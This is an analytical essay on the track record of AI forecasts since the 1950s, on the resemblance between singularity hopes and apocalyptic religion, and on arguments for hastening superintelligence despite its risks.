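In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, almost thirty years after the deadline. The theorem took until at least 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, though mathematicians could argue about how important that result was.

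Their prediction that critics would find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music is hard to score. Simon did not say which critics, and someone whose judgment he trusted had already told him that music composed by a computer at the University of Illinois was interesting.

Finally, they predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, "or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Gigerenzer and Goldstein recall that the speech drew heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians, and most of psychology never took this form. The version in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) ends at "qualitative statements", and a prediction worded that way would be almost impossible to get wrong.

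Simon and Newell had some reason for confidence. Their program could already find proofs in logic, another program played a fair game of checkers, and a manufacturer had a computer that designed small electric motors. But Simon warned his audience that there were still very few such programs.

I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, changed his forecast several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would arrive around 1979, with a range of about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978. In a 1965 paper he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, and in 1970 he estimated about 1994, give or take ten years. His central estimate was 20 years away in 1959 and 24 years away in 1970.

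### Dreyfus, Shannon and Lighthill

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, did much better for a while. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he compared AI research to alchemy. He described a cycle in which early successes led to lofty claims, followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. He also thought computers would struggle with ambiguous sentences, which people understand from context. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) found these points astonishingly prescient and thought he was often right for the right reasons.

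But Dreyfus went too far. He suggested that computers might be close to their limits, and that researchers could do nothing "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent". He wrote that in the long run they would have to think about machines that were not digital, yet today's leading AI systems all run on digital computers. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, partly defends Dreyfus, arguing that when he called something impossible for a digital computer, he often meant one programmed with explicit rules.

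A sensible reader in 1965 would probably have trusted the optimists about AI. In 1955 Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and two colleagues had proposed that ten researchers spend two months at Dartmouth College working on machines that use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They thought the group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems. Few people knew more about computers than these four, and Armstrong and colleagues consider the proposal careful and well organised, but its forecast was badly wrong. The IBM 701, which one of the four had designed, had about nine kilobytes of memory, so anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine was assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary.

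Shannon, the founder of information theory, became more cautious over time, and his later forecasts have probably held up best. In 1961 he said that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which large groups of parts work together and no single part has an easily described job. He thought such a design might be very hard for people to invent. His description fairly describes modern neural networks, although they run as software on ordinary chips. In 1963 he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells within a decade or two, unless brain science made a breakthrough.

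Governments came to share the critics' doubts. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that computers could not translate general scientific text and had no immediate prospect of it, and the government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council, and the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. The American military's research agency cut its AI funding around the same time.

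The committee was right about the immediate prospects, but pessimism about AI in general did not last long. In the early 1980s companies began to buy "expert systems", which apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow job. One checked computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Britain restored its AI funding. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, when the new boom was near its peak, because they feared what would happen when it ended.

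### Were the early researchers all so optimistic?

Muehlhauser went back to the original sources and found that the early hype about AI was real, especially between 1956 and 1973, but that people exaggerate it. Many remember the founders of the field as having promised human-level machines within twenty years. Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do", but few people who quote this add that he expected humans to keep an advantage in face-to-face services, in handling machinery on rough ground and in some kinds of problem-solving.

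Another often-quoted forecast appeared in *Life* magazine, which in 1970 quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said it. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". It claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months on its own, but one historian of AI wrote that the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

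In 1967 Minsky wrote that within a generation people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence. But a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field suggests that many of his colleagues disagreed. Of those who answered when computers would reach adult human intelligence, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said in more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. The largest group gave the answer that now looks best, even though people remember the period for its hype.

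Published forecasts of human-level AI then almost stopped. Later searches found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Hans Moravec. The excitement of the 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems. The familiar complaint that AI researchers have promised human-level machines in every decade is therefore wrong. A few of the most famous researchers did so in the first two decades, and the field was long embarrassed about it.

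Muehlhauser calls his review incomplete and unsystematic. He thinks he would probably have reached views like Shannon's if he had spent forty hours reading in the 1960s, but he admits he can never know, because he read the old papers already knowing how AI had progressed since.

### Ninety-five dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to measure how good such forecasts are. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 gave a date for a machine about as capable as a person. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, usually the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. He then compared the 62 forecasts by people with relevant expertise to the 33 by journalists, writers and amateurs.

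Experts' forecasts were commonly fifty years apart. Leaving out dates after 2100, the standard deviation, which measures how widely the dates spread around their average, was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. The most common prediction in both groups was that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made, with 34 per cent of experts and 39 per cent of the others expecting this. The 15 forecasts that had already failed by 2012 followed much the same pattern.

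Forecasters may favour twenty years because it is soon enough to make their work seem important, but far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong during their careers. Another theory, which Kevin Kelly named the Maes-Garreau law, is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 forecasts by estimating when each forecaster could expect to die. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the expected death, before or after. If the gaps between predicted dates and expected deaths had been spread evenly over sixty years, about nine would have fallen in that range by chance. There is therefore little sign that the forecasters were choosing dates to suit their own lifespans.

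Armstrong and Sotala had expected the forecasts to be poor, because people learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who forecast human-level AI in 1995 had never seen such a system and could expect to wait decades to find out. The experts contradicted each other so much that most of them had to be wrong, though nobody could say in 2012 which ones.

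The collection has problems. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates, survey results that the collectors had counted as one person's forecast, and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 individual forecasts in a later version and found that 46 came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 23 from one transhumanist's interviews in 2011 and 2012, and 18 from the futurists who had gathered around the Extropian and SL4 mailing lists in the 1990s. Experts and amateurs may have given similar answers partly because they had been talking to each other. Ordinary machine-learning researchers might have given quite different dates.

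### Adams, Vinge and Kurzweil

People extrapolated trends long before computers existed. Fisher and Severini recount how the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling. In 1909 he concluded that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The date now seems uncanny, but coal production was the wrong trend to base it on.

In March 1993, Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, which was impressive but well short of superhuman. He also gave a wider range, which runs until 2030. He based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Most participants at the 1992 workshop he described thought that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. The largest computers passed Moravec's estimate of that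 power long ago. Even if Vinge turns out to be wrong, his forecast will have been much closer than Good's.

Kurzweil is the easiest forecaster to score because he made so many dated predictions. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. The volunteers made 531 judgments in total, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Another 34 volunteers later judged 105 statements about 2019 from the same book.

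| Verdict | Statements about 2009 | Statements about 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Could not decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50% |

Armstrong and colleagues were impressed that 42 per cent of the judgments about Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were at least weakly favourable, because many of the predictions were quite specific. Other volunteers, in a less careful exercise, were harsher and rated 57 per cent false or weakly false. For his 2019 predictions, only 24 per cent of the judgments were at least weakly favourable. His predictions about virtual reality did particularly badly. For instance, he predicted that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images, and all the volunteers agreed that they did not.

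Kurzweil counted 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as right in one assessment, and 127 of 147 in another. He is a serious inventor, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* recounts that his work includes a machine that reads printed text aloud to blind people. But a forecaster who counts almost every miss as a hit cannot learn much from the misses. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu noticed the same habit in other futurists with poor records, who seldom examined their errors and used a few apparent successes to promote their next predictions. Armstrong and colleagues sensibly advise people to trust Kurzweil's model, in which computing keeps improving exponentially, more than his personal judgment.

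### Forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasters have also underestimated AI. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth summer, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 per cent said it would take more than 50 years, and another 41 per cent said it would never happen.

Even enthusiasts sometimes expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. At a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, 21 participants estimated when AI would have an even chance of reaching various milestones. They chose 2030 for passing the school exams of a nine-year-old and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel prize. Chatbots could pass such school exams by about 2023.

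Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates AI researchers predicted in a 2016 survey with what happened. The researchers expected AI to take until 2026 to write simple sorting programs in Python and to answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert. It did the first in 2021 and the second in 2022. But they also expected machines to beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as any person by about 2021. Neither had happened when the magazine compiled its table.

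AI's progress in mathematics surprised forecasters even more. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict how AI would do on a set of competition problems. They expected a score of about 13 per cent by the middle of 2022, but the best system scored about 50. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events, how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at about 2 per cent and the experts at about 9. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

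Sixteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's AI model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). He published it as 17 million lines of computer code instead of an ordinary paper. Two organisations that maintain the proof-checking software endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

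In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why some things are hard to forecast. They distinguished "grind", which gets done if enough people work at it, from "insight", which needs an idea that nobody has yet had. Managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take. The Riemann hypothesis needed insight, and they thought it was probably not about to be solved because it had already been open for so long. It remained unsolved for another fourteen years. If superintelligence also needs a few missing ideas, it could come much later than the curves suggest, or somebody could have the ideas next year.

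The AI blog Planned Obsolescence found that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews writes that he knew several people who staked their careers on AI becoming enormously important. He thought this was a pretty bad bet, but now says it succeeded beyond what he could have imagined. They were right that AI would be important, but that doesn't show it will be good for people.

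Some recent forecasts of AI progress have been too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasts for a test in which AIs fix faults in real software. The best score was 72 per cent when the forecasters began, and some of them expected about 90 by the end of the year because scores on such tests tend to climb quickly once they start rising. It ended the year at about 80. Forecasts were too optimistic in the 1960s, much too cautious about mathematics in 2021 and, in some cases, slightly too optimistic about software in 2025, so the direction of past errors is a poor guide to the next one. This record is a better reason to widen the range of expected dates than to move it earlier or later.

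### What experts expect now

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median respondent gave an even chance of such machines by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. The median respondent also gave a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of such machines, and a 75 per cent chance that it would follow within thirty.

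The average date for an even chance was 2081, four decades later than the median. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and a few very distant dates raise an average without affecting the median. A newspaper could have reported either figure as "what experts expect".

Forecasts by people who thought about AI for a living were not much closer together. According to the forum discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published an estimate in 2020 with a median date of 2050 for AI that would transform the world. In 2017, Yudkowsky had bet Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. But in December 2022, just after ChatGPT launched, Yudkowsky guessed that making it bigger would not be enough to produce AGI.

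The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals (those better than 90% of their colleagues) in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

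The milestone is very demanding, which may explain why people who had just watched AI do so well at mathematics gave surprisingly late dates. If AI surpassed the best scientists, programmers and accountants in 2032 and the best judges in 2047, the correct answer would be 2047. Müller and Bostrom asked only about most professions and typical workers, so the two surveys do not show that experts have pushed their dates back by ten years.

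Superforecasters earn their reputation mainly on questions about the next year or so, and nobody has shown that their skill extends to questions about the next twenty years. The low odds they gave AI of winning the mathematics medal are a reason to suspect that they are still too cautious in predicting AI progress. The experts in that tournament were only slightly better.

Forecasters now get more feedback than they used to. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. The questions covered periods from six months to more than six years ahead, and Open Philanthropy (2023) could score 69 of them by June 2023. Forecasters lacked this kind of practice when Armstrong and Sotala found experts no better than amateurs, but it mostly teaches people to forecast machines' scores.

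### Benefits with a date

Nearly all of these forecasts are about what machines would be able to do. The 95 dates that Armstrong and Sotala studied are all for advances in machines, rather than for when people would be healthier, richer or less busy. Müller and Bostrom did ask how human-level AI would affect humanity in the long run. On average, respondents gave a 52 per cent chance that the effect would be good or extremely good, and 31 per cent that it would be bad or extremely bad. But they were not asked which benefits people would get, or when.

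Dated forecasts of benefits are rare enough to fit the best-known ones into a short table.

| Benefit | Forecaster | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People no longer need to work | Good, 1959 | 1972–1989 | Wrong |
| Machines take on the hardest problems in science | Good, 1962 | 1978 | Wrong by decades |
| AI could end war and poverty | AI researchers, according to *Life*, 1970 | About 1985 | Wrong, if anyone said it |
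| Ten years of continuous economic growth | Kurzweil, 1999 | 2009 | Wrong |
| Life expectancy of over 100 | Kurzweil, 1999 | 2019 | Wrong; about 73 worldwide |
| Most major diseases overcome and ageing greatly slowed | Kurzweil, 2005 | 2010s | Wrong |
| Tiny robots reverse ageing, and table-top machines make almost anything | Kurzweil, 2005 | 2020s | Due by the end of 2029, and nowhere near |
| An end to all disease | Hassabis, 2025 | About 2035 | Open |

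Kurzweil was unlucky with his economic forecast, because the ten years it covered ended in the worst recession since the 1930s. Hassabis was more careful than the table suggests. He told *60 Minutes* that an end to disease was within reach, maybe in the next decade or so.

None of the benefits forecast to arrive by now came on time. This record is worse than that for abilities, where forecasters have been wrong in both directions. But there are only six of these benefit forecasts, five by the same two men, and we can learn very little from some of the failures. Good expected people to stop working because an ultraintelligent machine would do everything for them. Nobody built the machine, so the fact that people still had jobs in 1989 is no evidence about what would happen if somebody did.

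Kurzweil's medical forecasts are a fairer test, because he expected those benefits to come from biotechnology and steadily improving computers, well before superintelligence. Computers improved much as he predicted, but his forecasts of what they would do for patients were far less accurate. American life expectancy was 78.7 years in 2010 and 78.8 in 2019, and heart disease and cancer were the leading causes of death in both years.

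The volunteers considered his most accurate prediction for 2019 to be that society would still have an underclass. Some of his predictions about everyday life failed because of people's preferences rather than the technology. He had predicted that most teaching and meetings would be remote by 2019, which the volunteers marked false. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people preferred to be in the same room. A year later, the pandemic made the prediction true in much of the world.

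To forecast a benefit from AI, people have to guess both when a capable enough AI will arrive and how long the benefit will take after that. Recent forecasters have often guessed too late a date for the AI, while Kurzweil allowed too little time for the benefits to follow. Suppose someone expects the AI in 2040 and a cure for Alzheimer's disease five years later. If the AI arrives in 2030 and the cure takes another fifteen years, the forecast of a cure in 2045 will be right even though both guesses were off by ten years.

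## Does it matter that the hopes resemble a religion?

Groups that expect the return of Christ have often had to move the date, and so have people who forecast thinking machines. In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Singler and Watts (2024) suggest viewing AI as a millenarian project, whose followers await a sudden change to a perfect world, because human-level AI always seems to lie in the future. This comparison has become less convincing because, unlike people waiting for the Second Coming, AI researchers have had many partial results, from chess in 1997 to gold-medal mathematics in 2025. But the hopes resemble a religion in other ways too, and some critics think this is enough to dismiss them.

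### Heaven, resurrection and God

| In apocalyptic religion | In the hopes for superintelligence | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| God will soon transform the world | The singularity will transform it, perhaps within decades | People have to bring it about, and may fail |
| The righteous rise from the dead in perfect bodies | Ageing ends, or people upload their minds. Moravec and Kurzweil also expect computers to recreate the dead | Anything made of parts can still break |
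| God knows everything, can do anything and is good | A superintelligence far outperforms people and wants to help | It obeys the laws of physics, and its designers may get its goals wrong |
| The faithful understand what is coming | A few Singularitarians take seriously what most people find absurd | Everybody gets the benefits, including those who scoffed |

Yudkowsky made the last of these differences part of his definition of a Singularitarian. Singularitarians had to be willing to share whatever fate awaited most of humanity, so someone who expected the first uploaded person to take over the universe, and wanted to be that person, did not qualify. He thought the forces involved would be far too large for anyone's ideology to make a difference.

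Hell is mostly, though not entirely, missing from these hopes. In 2010 a member of LessWrong called Roko argued that a future superintelligence might torment simulated copies of people who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it, as punishment. Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying the post had psychologically damaged some readers. Others on the forum said they had met the same idea in Sunday school. The humanist chaplain Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, lists threats of damnation, rituals and digital deities among the things AI culture shares with religion.

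### Believers who saw the likeness

Some people who took the singularity seriously made the comparison themselves, in the 1998 debate on Vinge's essay. The science-fiction writer David Brin placed the idea in a long tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher level of existence through knowledge and skill. His examples were Marxism, Freud's psychology, eugenics, nuclear power too cheap to meter, space colonies, and the belief that encrypting every message would set everyone free. He noticed that these dreams often came with contempt for ordinary society, which he said was often unkind to philosophers and nerds.

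Brin then said he believed in a coming singularity himself: "The alternative is simply too awful to accept." Weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly, he explained, that only a rapid growth in sanity and wisdom could save everyone. That is a good reason to want a singularity, but not to expect one. He did add that education and good sense in Western countries had never been higher, which is at least evidence about whether one is likely. Still, his argument came close to the wishful dreaming he had warned against earlier in the same short comment.

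Max More was more careful. He wrote that the singularity combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", and that people should examine the mixture critically because it was so attractive. His objections were about experiments, money and slow institutions, and did not rely on the resemblance to religion.

Other participants were uneasy for similar reasons. Broderick asked whether people who hoped technology would rescue them from death were like the followers of a cargo cult. He quoted Sandberg, who thought the idea of becoming more than human fitted people's minds "too well" and made them feel helpless as well as hopeful, because if the change was destiny, there was nothing for anyone to do.

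### Scholars of religion

The most detailed comparison is *Apocalyptic AI* by Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion. He compared popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation. He found three elements in both: people feel alienated in the world as it is, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies.

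In Moravec's books the alienation comes from having a body. People learn slowly, forget quickly and then die. He called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst thing about personal death. Computers provide the new world, and an uploaded mind takes the place of the purified body. Kurzweil hardly hid the resemblance. He described his work as a spiritual quest, wrote that people needed a new religion, and included a joke picture of himself as a street prophet in *The Singularity Is Near*.

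Geraci's account fits these two men very well, but he chose the books in which the pattern was strongest. It fits Bostrom's 2003 paper much less well, since Bostrom did not regard a good outcome as inevitable. The pattern also leaves out several of the early hopes, such as ending poverty and curing disease, which are not specifically religious because aid agencies and hospitals share them.

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci goes further and argues that the hopes come from the Jewish and Christian ideas that pervade Western culture. He contrasts this with Japan, where followers of Shinto find sacred power in objects as well as people. When Japanese factories installed their first robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. People could give robots a place in the existing world, so they had no need to expect robots to replace it.

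Japan and the United States differ in too many ways for the contrast between them to establish the cause. People with no Christian background have had similar hopes. The hero of the Mesopotamian *Epic of Gilgamesh* seeks immortality, and a Buddhist text describes a future without war or want in which people will live for 80,000 years. A fear of death, which almost everyone has, would explain all of these hopes without any influence from the Book of Revelation.

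A 2016 survey of LessWrong readers offers a little evidence on this question. About 84 per cent of respondents held no religious views, but only about 30 per cent came from families without a religion. Many of them must have given up a faith, and perhaps they wanted something to replace it. Or perhaps people who are willing to reject their parents' religion are also willing to hold views about AI that most people around them don't share.

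Geraci also looked for the hopes among people who build robots. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many told him they had never discussed such claims. Many of the older staff had read Moravec's first book, and quite a few students knew the ideas from science fiction. In a survey he advertised on hobby websites, 30 per cent of robot enthusiasts had read at least one book of this kind. He concluded that robotics research did not depend on these hopes, although they influenced the public, some officials and a few rich sponsors.

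He thought the hopes deserved study because of their influence, whether or not they were plausible. He told AI and Faith only that he did not expect to upload his own mind.

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied believers in person at a two-day conference of about 60 people, held at a British university by a philosophical society of mostly young, male transhumanists. One speaker said there was a strong ethical duty to end suffering in every creature that can feel, and wanted to use technology to make people happier from birth. The organisers were looking for a single rule from which all ethical decisions would follow. When Singler told them this sounded rather like a search for God, they strongly denied it. She also thought their hope grew out of anxiety about the present. This is plausible, though anyone who wants to end suffering must think something is wrong with the world.

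Another of her studies helps to show that religious language is a poor guide to what people believe. For *Blessed by the algorithm*, Singler (2020) collected 181 tweets that used this phrase between 2014 and 2019. Most came from people whose videos had done well, who had received good music recommendations, or who had been lucky with their work. The best-known tweet quoted a driver for the taxi service Lyft, which used a program to assign jobs. Some of the tweets were plainly jokes, and it was hard to tell which of the others were serious. Since people use religious language even about a taxi app, a few references to gods in a book about superintelligence are very weak evidence of what its writer believes.

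Singler also discusses the scholar Randall Reed's argument that a superintelligence really might have godlike power, whatever led people to imagine it. She replies that this overlooks how far such scenarios are products of a culture already full of apocalyptic stories. She may well be right about where the scenarios came from, but Reed's point still holds, because their origin doesn't affect how powerful a machine that could outthink every government would be.

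### Carrico's critique

The sharpest attack of this kind is a blog post by Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric. *A Superlative Schema* (Carrico, 2007) argues that transhumanists take an ordinary human aim and inflate it until it resembles an attribute of God. The inflated aim is exciting because of that resemblance, but it still sounds sensible because it started as an ordinary one.

| Attribute of God | "Superlative" version | What it really depends on |
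|---|---|---|
| Knows everything | Superintelligence | Science and other knowledge that people test together |
| Can do anything | Vastly increased powers, above all a very long life | Healthcare that people consent to, and sensible public policy |
| Is perfectly good | Superabundance | Public investment and private business that serve the general welfare |

The clearest case is medicine, where better treatments come from researchers, hospitals, taxpayers, regulators and patients who agree to take part in trials. These groups want different things, so they have to argue about which diseases matter most and who should pay. In Carrico's view, someone who talks about defeating death borrows the credibility of this work but leaves out the people who do it. The aim becomes a private escape from the human condition, which a machine is supposed to provide one day.

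Carrico thinks the main loss is politics, by which he means the endless work of settling disagreements between people who share a world. An all-powerful helper would make that work unnecessary, but he replies that any future people will have limits too, and that "we will never transcend our need of one another". He also thinks believers neglect urgent present problems and identify more with imaginary future beings than with their neighbours. He considers the technology itself almost irrelevant.

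In a later post answering the transhumanist Michael Anissimov, he turned this into a dilemma. If "superlongevity" just means better healthcare, nearly everyone already supports it and nobody needs to join a movement. If it means something else, the movement cannot take credit for the achievements of medicine.

A third possibility is that somebody wants medicine to pursue a goal it mostly isn't pursuing. Most medical research is about individual diseases, and a person might reasonably want more of it to be about ageing itself. A reader of Carrico's blog pointed out that campaigners against cancer and HIV had changed what scientists studied by asking for this sort of shift. Carrico also wrote that talk about superintelligence would not help anyone who worked on practical software. That claim looks much less convincing now that DeepMind, which someone from these circles helped to found, has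 produced AlphaFold.

The comparison with God has weak points as well. Theologians have long struggled to explain how a God who knows about every evil, and could prevent it, can also be perfectly good. Carrico thinks the inflated hopes inherit this incoherence. But he concedes that no technology is all-powerful, and a machine can be far cleverer than people without being so, so the contradiction need not arise. One of his readers quoted Broderick making much the same point about immortality to the Extropians, that a conscious being has to be made of parts, so something could always destroy it. The comparison also pairs God's perfect goodness with material abundance, which is not much like it, and Friendly AI would have been a closer match.

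Carrico's point about politics holds up better. The early writers did say remarkably little about who would decide how people used a superintelligence.

Another reader objected that people have to think about the distant future to act well today. If a five-year-old might live for a thousand years and a fifty-year-old could not, that would be a reason to save the child first. Even a 1 per cent chance of an extra thousand years would add ten years to the child's expected life. Carrico answered that he had nothing against foresight, but wanted it to start from present problems and allow for many possible futures. This is sensible advice, but neither following it nor calling the hope religious helps anyone work out whether the chance is 1 per cent or zero.

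### The rule against magic

Yudkowsky anticipated this accusation. One of the *Singularitarian Principles* requires followers to treat the singularity as a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". His test was that something done by pressing a button is technology, while something done by chanting a spell is magic. Someone who thought that the singularity would set off Armageddon could still be a Singularitarian, but had to keep the two terms distinct and keep the belief out of the engineering. He wanted others to regard anyone who broke the rule as a "poser", because he feared that cranks would take over the idea once it became public.

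He tried to guard against other habits of religious movements. He said the Principles were not articles of faith, that people could reject most of them without losing their status, and that neither he nor Vinge had authority over anyone. He admitted he might be a fanatic, but promised to keep laughing at himself and never to excuse bad thinking because it served the cause.

In *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* (2011), a later believer writing as Singularity Utopia called the singularity the opposite of religion. The writer argued that religious people have faith that supernatural powers will perform miracles, while believers in the singularity have confidence in human skill.

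This defence has some merit. Yudkowsky's rule also excluded the idea that the singularity had to happen for moral reasons. Unlike a destined event, one with ordinary causes may fail to happen, and critics can question each step that is supposed to lead to it, as Thorstad and Hanson did.

But people can reason badly about natural events. The argument that persuaded the young Yudkowsky that any superintelligence would be ethical involved nothing supernatural, and it was still wrong. He could not have caught the mistake by following a rule about how believers should talk.

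### What the likeness is evidence of

One of Carrico's readers observed that the wish to be well lies behind both homeopathy and antibiotics. Doctors learned that only antibiotics cure infections by testing both treatments, not by studying patients' motives. People told stories about flying for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. So neither the age of a hope nor the comfort it brings can show that it is false.

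A person's belief in a claim is weaker evidence for it when she finds the claim comforting. Suppose a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and a clever person studies it and comes to believe it. If she is sceptical, she might accept it 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false, so her belief should raise our estimate to 80 per cent. If she longs for the claim to be true, she might accept it 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 60 per cent when it is false, so her belief should raise our estimate only to 60 per cent. If she would have believed it whatever she found, our estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

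It never falls below 50, however strong her longing is. So learning that believers had a motive is a reason to give up whatever confidence you gained from their belief, but not to treat that belief as evidence against the claim. Nor does the motive make their arguments any weaker, since anybody can check an argument without trusting the person who made it.

The motive in this case was strong. Yudkowsky wrote that because he was working to end all the world's evils, he could look any suffering person in the eye, free of the guilt that most people in rich countries feel. "All you have to do," he wrote, "is try to help save the world." The belief itself gave him that feeling, decades before any cure and whether or not the plan could work. That kind of reward could start the affective death spiral he later described.

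Brin's list offers a better argument than resemblance alone. If movements of this type have usually failed to deliver what they promised, that is a reason to expect the next one to fail, just as the poor record of AI forecasts is a reason to distrust a new date. Nuclear power worked, for example, but it never delivered the promised electricity "too cheap to meter". But Brin picked movements that people remember for their excesses. In 1626 Francis Bacon imagined an island where scientists cured diseases and prolonged life, and in 1801 Edward Jenner predicted that his vaccine would wipe out smallpox. Smallpox is now gone, and people live more than twice as long on average as they did in Jenner's time, although they still die.

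That record fits a modest version of the hopes fairly well but gives almost no support to the grandest one. The hope of ending death needs better evidence than the hope of curing one disease, because it is more comforting and much further from anything people have managed before.

Sceptics can also take comfort in their beliefs. Many people told Broderick that life would lose its sweetness without death. He thought they sounded like prisoners with no prospect of escape who had persuaded themselves they didn't want one. He may have been unfair, since a person can sincerely think that a life needs an end. But someone who expects to die whatever happens has a motive for finding death acceptable, which is a reason to check their arguments too.

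## What harm can hopes that are too high do?

The more people expect to gain from superintelligence, the more danger seems worth facing to get it. Someone who expects too much may therefore accept a gamble they should refuse, risking everyone else's life as well as their own.

### The argument for haste

In the *Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky put the number of deaths at 150,000 a day and argued that humanity's best chance was to create the singularity "as fast as possible". He wrote that a later generation would face the same choice, after many people now living had died of old age. He also thought a long delay would require coercion, which would push the research into secret projects, probably run by rogue states or terrorists. He wrote that even a superintelligence certain to exterminate humanity "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share".

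Bostrom came to a milder conclusion in 2003. With the danger from nanotechnology in mind, he wanted superintelligence "as soon as possible", but only with great care.

The daily death toll is a weaker argument for haste than it seems. At 150,000 deaths a day, a one-year delay would mean about 55 million deaths, assuming superintelligence would have prevented them all. That was just under 1 per cent of the six billion people then alive. On a simple count of lives, a one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by one percentage point.

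The argument becomes much stronger when people count years of life instead of lives. Suppose someone has 40 years left, expects 1,000 years if superintelligence succeeds, and will die at once if it fails. If *p* is the chance of failure, they would expect the gamble to give them (1 − *p*) × 1,000 years on average, which is more than 40 whenever *p* is below 96 per cent. If success would really bring only 50 years, *p* would have to be below 20 per cent.

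| Years of life if superintelligence succeeds | Highest risk of death worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20% |
| 60 | 33% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 200 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

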